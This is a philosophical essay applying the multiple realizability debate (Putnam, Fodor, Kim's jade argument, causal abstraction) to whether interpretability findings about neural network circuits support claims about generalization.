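The usual example is pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the thesis allows pain to be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a different state in an extraterrestrial. These states are the "realizers" of pain. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes variation in both the mechanism and the materials a thing can be made from. In neural networks, the variation is nearly always in the mechanism.

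Hilary Putnam brought multiple realizability into philosophy of mind in 1967, as an objection to the theory that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992), he says that a defender of the theory has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam argued that there is no such state.

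*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) extended the argument to every science above physics. Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, applies to exchanges of wampum, dollar bills and cheques. A physical description of all these exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Economists don't need one, because what the exchanges have in common is economic. Fodor thought that psychology was probably similar, and that a nervous system may well reach one psychological end "by a wide variety of neurological means". The means could vary within a single animal as well as between species.

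### No particular layout, or no localized layout?

Applied to networks, the argument is that many circuits could compute a function such as adding two numbers. Any one of them is sufficient, so none of them is necessary. If a network lacks the circuit that researchers found in another network, we have no reason to think it can't add.

Multiple realizability alone doesn't refute the requirement claim, because that claim is about the kind of layout a mechanism must have, not its exact layout. Corkscrews come in many designs, but they are all rigid. Similarly, someone could accept that countless circuits can perform addition and still insist that every one of them is localized and consistent.

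A network that generalizes without a consistently localized circuit would refute the claim that generalization requires one. To remove localization, we could replace each neuron in a localized circuit with 1,000 copies that each pass on a thousandth of the original's output. The total is the same on every input, so the network generalizes exactly as well as before, but ablating any one copy removes only 0.1 percent of that neuron's contribution. To remove consistency as well, we could build two complete circuits for the same rule and let something irrelevant decide which one runs, such as whether the prompt has an even number of tokens. The network would give the same answers as before, but different parts would compute them on different inputs.

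So the requirement claim does not hold for all possible networks, unless "the mechanism" can include both circuits and the switch between them, in which case the claim requires very little. It might still hold for the networks that training produces, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Coarse functions and fine structures

Some philosophers doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor supposed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that many apparent cases come from describing mental states at a coarser grain than brain states. If we count whatever humans and octopuses do when injured as "pain", but count every chemical difference as a different brain state, one mental state will correspond to many brain states. If we describe both at the same grain, the one-to-many relation may disappear.

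Small networks seem to use two procedures for modular addition, the clock and the pizza. These are one function with two structures only if we describe the function coarsely and the structure finely. At a coarse level, both networks add modulo 59 by placing numbers on several circles and combining the results, so they share a function and a structure. At a fine level, the structures differ because the clock adds angles and the pizza takes midpoints, but the functions also differ, since the pizza's score for the right answer depends more on the gap between the two numbers being added than the clock's does.

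For questions about generalization, though, that mismatch seems legitimate. Whether a network generalizes depends on whether its answers are right, not on small differences in the scores behind a right answer. So the coarse description of the function is the relevant one, and it's reasonable to ask how many finely described structures satisfy it.

Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, which is why they can find the "same" area in different species. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this reasoning doesn't extend to artificial networks. To count part of a network as a prefrontal cortex, one would have to define the prefrontal cortex by its function alone, which would make it multiply realizable. The same is true when researchers call heads in two different models "name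 movers", because the label describes a role that quite different weights could fill.

### Which differences count?

Lawrence Shapiro asked when a difference between two realizers matters. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove a cork in the same way, because both metals contribute rigidity. A waiter's corkscrew, which works as a single lever, and a winged one, which has two arms and a set of teeth, remove it in different ways. Shapiro and Thomas Polger developed this approach in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Ross (2020) notes in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* that they use causal or functional facts to separate real cases of multiple realization from pseudo-cases.

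By this test, two clock networks that use different frequencies are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, because the networks differ in their parts but not in how they add. The clock and the pizza are more like the waiter's corkscrew and the winged one, if their procedures differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that both networks start from midpoints, the case for that comparison is weaker and depends on what the later layers do differently. The test can't resolve that dispute, but it shows that resolving it would take evidence of a difference in the steps that produce the answer, rather than in which neurons carry them out.

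Shapiro concluded from this that two realizers are really one mechanism if they don't differ in any way that matters to the function. If they do differ in such a way, there is little reason to expect them to share much besides the function. Two networks with different mechanisms might therefore agree on every sum in the test but on almost nothing outside it.

None of this identifies a single correct grain, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there isn't one. Mechanisms are nested, so a step that is basic at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. They recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. For judging generalization, the best grain is presumably the one whose descriptions predict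 the model's answers on new inputs.

The best level of explanation won't always be the finest. Ross discusses an objection from Elliott Sober, who holds that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse. If a smoker gets cancer, the particular carcinogen in those cigarettes explains it, even if other brands contain different ones. Ross answers that this is true of single cases, but that the multiple realizability argument concerns types. An explanation of why smoking in general causes cancer has to cover all the brands. Similarly, a list of active neurons may fully explain how a model got 44 + 22 right, but it doesn't explain why the model also gets other sums right using different neurons.

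### Jade

Kim accepted that mental states are multiply realizable but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this (see the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*). His main example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures.

Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green, so "jade is green" looks like a very well confirmed law. They then learn from their records that every sample was jadeite, one of the two minerals called jade. They still have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about the color of nephrite, the other mineral. Philosophers would say "jade is green" is not *projectible*, meaning that the observed instances don't support predictions about the next one, because the next one might be nephrite.

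Kim shows what would go wrong if people ignored this. Suppose that observations have confirmed "all Fs are G".

1. Every F that is G is also an instance of "everything that is F or H is G", whatever H may be.
2. If instances always confirm a generalization, that broader statement is now well confirmed too.
3. It implies that all Hs are G.
4. So observing Fs has confirmed a claim about Hs, without anyone examining a single H.

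The inference can be badly wrong. If F is "sum in numerals" and H is "sum in Italian words", a model's success with numerals would prove that it can add in Italian, but the models that de Varda and colleagues tested were usually right in numerals and usually wrong in Italian.

An obvious objection is that any category can be split in two. Emeralds are all either African or non-African, and nobody thinks that this undermines "emeralds are green". Kim replies that describing a category with "or" is harmless when its members are alike in the relevant respects. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the respects that determine their colour, so evidence about one carries over to the other. Jadeite and nephrite may not be alike in the respects that determine the property being studied, so evidence about one may not carry over to the other.

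He then applies this to pain. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If Martians feel pain through a completely different mechanism, the human evidence is no reason to expect that such pains would make them anxious too. Kim concludes that a multiply realized kind like pain can't appear in scientific laws, and that psychology must break up into separate theories for humans, reptiles and so on. Some philosophers reject that conclusion, including McClamrock in *Emergence Unscathed*. But one can accept the narrower point about evidence without deciding whether psychology is a unified science.

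### Two mechanisms in one model

Kim mentions in passing that a single system could have alternative mechanisms for one function. Self-repair suggests that language models sometimes do. An explanation or safety monitor that covers only one mechanism may therefore miss the same behaviour when the model produces it by another.

It creates a problem for ordinary testing too. Imagine a model that adds with mechanism A on 70 percent of the problems its users give it and with mechanism B on the rest. It has passed 200 test problems out of 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that before testing every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely for each mechanism, and that the success of one says nothing about the other. After n successes and no failures, the chance that a mechanism gets its next problem right is then

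$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

provided that the next problem resembles the tested ones. The same perfect score can mean quite different things:

| Model | Test problems | Expected accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for everything | 200 | 99.5% |
| Two mechanisms, only A tested | 200 on A, 0 on B | 84.7% |
| Two mechanisms, both tested | 140 on A, 60 on B | 99.0% |

In the second row, the untested mechanism corresponds to nephrite. Consistency is valuable because it lets evidence from some inputs bear on others. This argument differs from the argument from economy because it doesn't assume that a single mechanism is more likely to be a rule. A second mechanism makes testing harder, since someone has to know that it exists and which problems it handles, but the last row shows that it isn't a defect in itself.

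Kim's argument also requires a sensible level of detail for telling mechanisms apart. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap in neurons between one input and the next, so if any difference in parts made a separate kind, nearly every prompt would have its own kind of mechanism and no test would support any prediction. Kim counts two realizers as different kinds only if their causal powers differ, which the transfer tests that Bayat Makou and colleagues ran come close to checking. By that standard, their circuits for rare and common words belong to one kind, like African and non-African emeralds, while those for copying and table lookup are two different kinds, like jadeite and nephrite.

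Even a perfectly uniform mechanism only lets us predict how a model will process a new input. Kim's argument rests on the principle that similar causes have similar effects, so if the same mechanism is at work on the new input, we can expect it to do the same thing. As with BERT's word-matching heads, what it does may be incorrect for that input.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor had already denied Kim's premise in 1974, holding that whether the events a generalization covers have anything physical in common is "entirely irrelevant" to how well confirmed it is. On this view, economists who have tested Gresham's law on coins and notes don't have to test it again on cheques.

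In a second paper called *Special sciences*, Fodor (1997) argued against Kim that jade is a poor model for pain. He held that we have to find out whether a kind supports predictions across its realizers, and that the sciences above physics have many generalizations that hold across very different realizers. He could not explain why such generalizations exist. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from Fodor's question, which Loewer reads as asking how independent laws of psychology or economics are possible if physics is complete. Loewer objects that Fodor wavers between two kinds of independence, one about what we can know and the other about what the world is like.

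For trained networks, we can at least partly explain the regularities that Fodor found mysterious. Training rewards correct outputs mostly regardless of how a network produces them, so different mechanisms end up agreeing on the kinds of input that training covered. Natural selection may have made differently built pyloric circuits agree in the same way. But this explanation gives no reason to expect agreement on inputs that training never covered, which are the ones that matter for generalization. Kim's caution is the better guide for those inputs, although Fodor seems to be right about familiar ones.

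The two philosophers were mostly thinking of variation between systems, such as humans and Martians. Kim would handle this by studying each type of system separately. He adds that human psychology is possible as a science only because people happen not to differ too much in how their brains realize it. The equivalent for language models is to study each trained model separately, because it may work differently from the others. The differences among the 100 copies of BERT suggest this is wise. But they don't count against any one copy, since each might use a single mechanism on every input and be easy to test.

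Variation *within* one system weakens the inference more, because findings on the tested inputs then no longer support conclusions about inputs the same model will meet later. It is also the only kind of variation that bears on the requirement claim, which concerns the parts that one network uses from input to input.

### Learning the rules from the pieces

McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability supports *ontological autonomy*, which means that mental states aren't identical with types of brain state. They deny that it implies *methodological autonomy*, which means that one can and should study the mind without studying the brain. They think Fodor and others conflated the two when they argued that psychologists can ignore the brain because a function can have many implementations.

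Their example is chess. People can play it with a wooden set, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn has nothing to do with size or shape. Someone who wants advice on using pawns can ignore what they are made of, but that is because the person already knows the rules. An observer who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a good deal from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike, since this suggests that they all move the same way. The observer wouldn't have that clue with coconuts, but it is still useful when a standard set provides it.

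McGrath and Russin use the same distinction against Bechtel and Mundale, who argued that mental states are not multiply realized because, if they were, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and it plainly isn't. As the chess example illustrates, neuroscience could be relevant even if mental states were multiply realized, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Like the observer, interpretability researchers usually know the rule that defines the task but not the rule that the model follows. Nanda and colleagues read trigonometric identities from their network's weights to work out how it added, and the existence of other ways to add did not weaken that evidence.

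Consistent localization can be seen as a clue of the same sort as the matching pieces in the front row. Multiple realizability affects what it means when the clue is *missing*. In these two invented cases, finding a localized mechanism is equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3 and even odds at the start:

| | Found in networks that generalize | Found in networks that don't | Probability of generalization if found | If not found |
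|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rules have localized implementations | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Most rules have scattered implementations | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

In the second case, a researcher who finds nothing localized learns very little. The more ways there are to implement a rule without localizing it, the closer that last figure comes to 50 percent. So someone can take multiple realizability seriously and still treat a localized mechanism as good evidence of generalization, as long as they don't treat its absence as equally good evidence against it.

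### The same function, but over which inputs?

All of these arguments depend on the premise that two implementations compute the same function, which is only ever true over some set of inputs. For example, a calculation and a lookup table that covers 1 to 10 both realize the function that doubles the numbers from 1 to 10, but only the calculation realizes doubling in general.

The same restriction applies to explanations of how a network works. In the causal abstraction framework that Geiger and colleagues formalize, a simple high-level model explains a network if interventions on the two have matching results. For a set of inputs D, the condition is roughly

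$$\tau(M_{\text{Imp}(i)}(x)) = M^*_i(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

Here M is the network, M* is the simple model, and τ translates the network's states into the simple model's terms. For an intervention i on the simple model, Imp(i) is the corresponding intervention on the network. This test is demanding because the network and the simple model have to match under intervention as well as when they run normally. But a wrong explanation can pass it if D is too narrow.

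Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the *first* input to a middle unit and from there to the output. The second input goes to a side unit that affects nothing. In all the available data, the two inputs happen to be equal. A researcher proposes that the *second* input sets the middle unit, which sets the output.

| Inputs | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction of the wrong explanation |
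|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Set middle unit to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Set middle unit to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | None | 0 | 1 |

The explanation passes every test on the first four rows, including the interventions, but fails on different inputs. It was already wrong about how the network worked on the familiar inputs, though the data could not reveal the error.

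The name-completion templates have the same flaw, because in all of them the name that occurs once is also the indirect object. An accurate explanation of the toy network would include the condition under which it holds ("provided that the two inputs are equal"), and explanations in circuit studies could do the same.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. For any finite list of tested inputs, one can construct a second network that matches the first on every listed input and outputs the first network's answer plus 1 on all others. Nobody expects training to produce such a network, but ruling it out requires an assumption about what networks are like, and experiments on the listed inputs can't establish that assumption. Méloux and colleagues met a related problem when they found thousands of explanations for one small network, but here the rival explanations disagree about new inputs.

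Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish. Their analogy is two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a rule and a heuristic that agree on every familiar input can be distinguished by an input on which they give different answers.

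Joshi and colleagues also point out that this restriction often goes unstated. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. One common pattern was to describe a finding from a single input distribution as if it held generally. The count depends on how one reads everyday verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments.

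Joshi and colleagues borrow the idea of *transportability* from causal inference to describe when a causal finding carries over to new conditions. An effect measured in one setting is transportable to another if there is a justified account of how the two settings differ and why the differences don't change the effect. For instance, the results of a drug trial on adults apply to children only if the drug's effect doesn't depend on anything that changes with age.

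A fixed model uses the same weights on every input, but inputs can differ in which parts of the model they engage, what values reach those parts, and whether something else in the network outweighs their output. Consistency covers only the first of these, which researchers can check by measuring whether the usual circuit is active on the new inputs. They also have to check the other two, because an added adverb weakened Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit and memorized sums overrode Du and colleagues' addition circuit.
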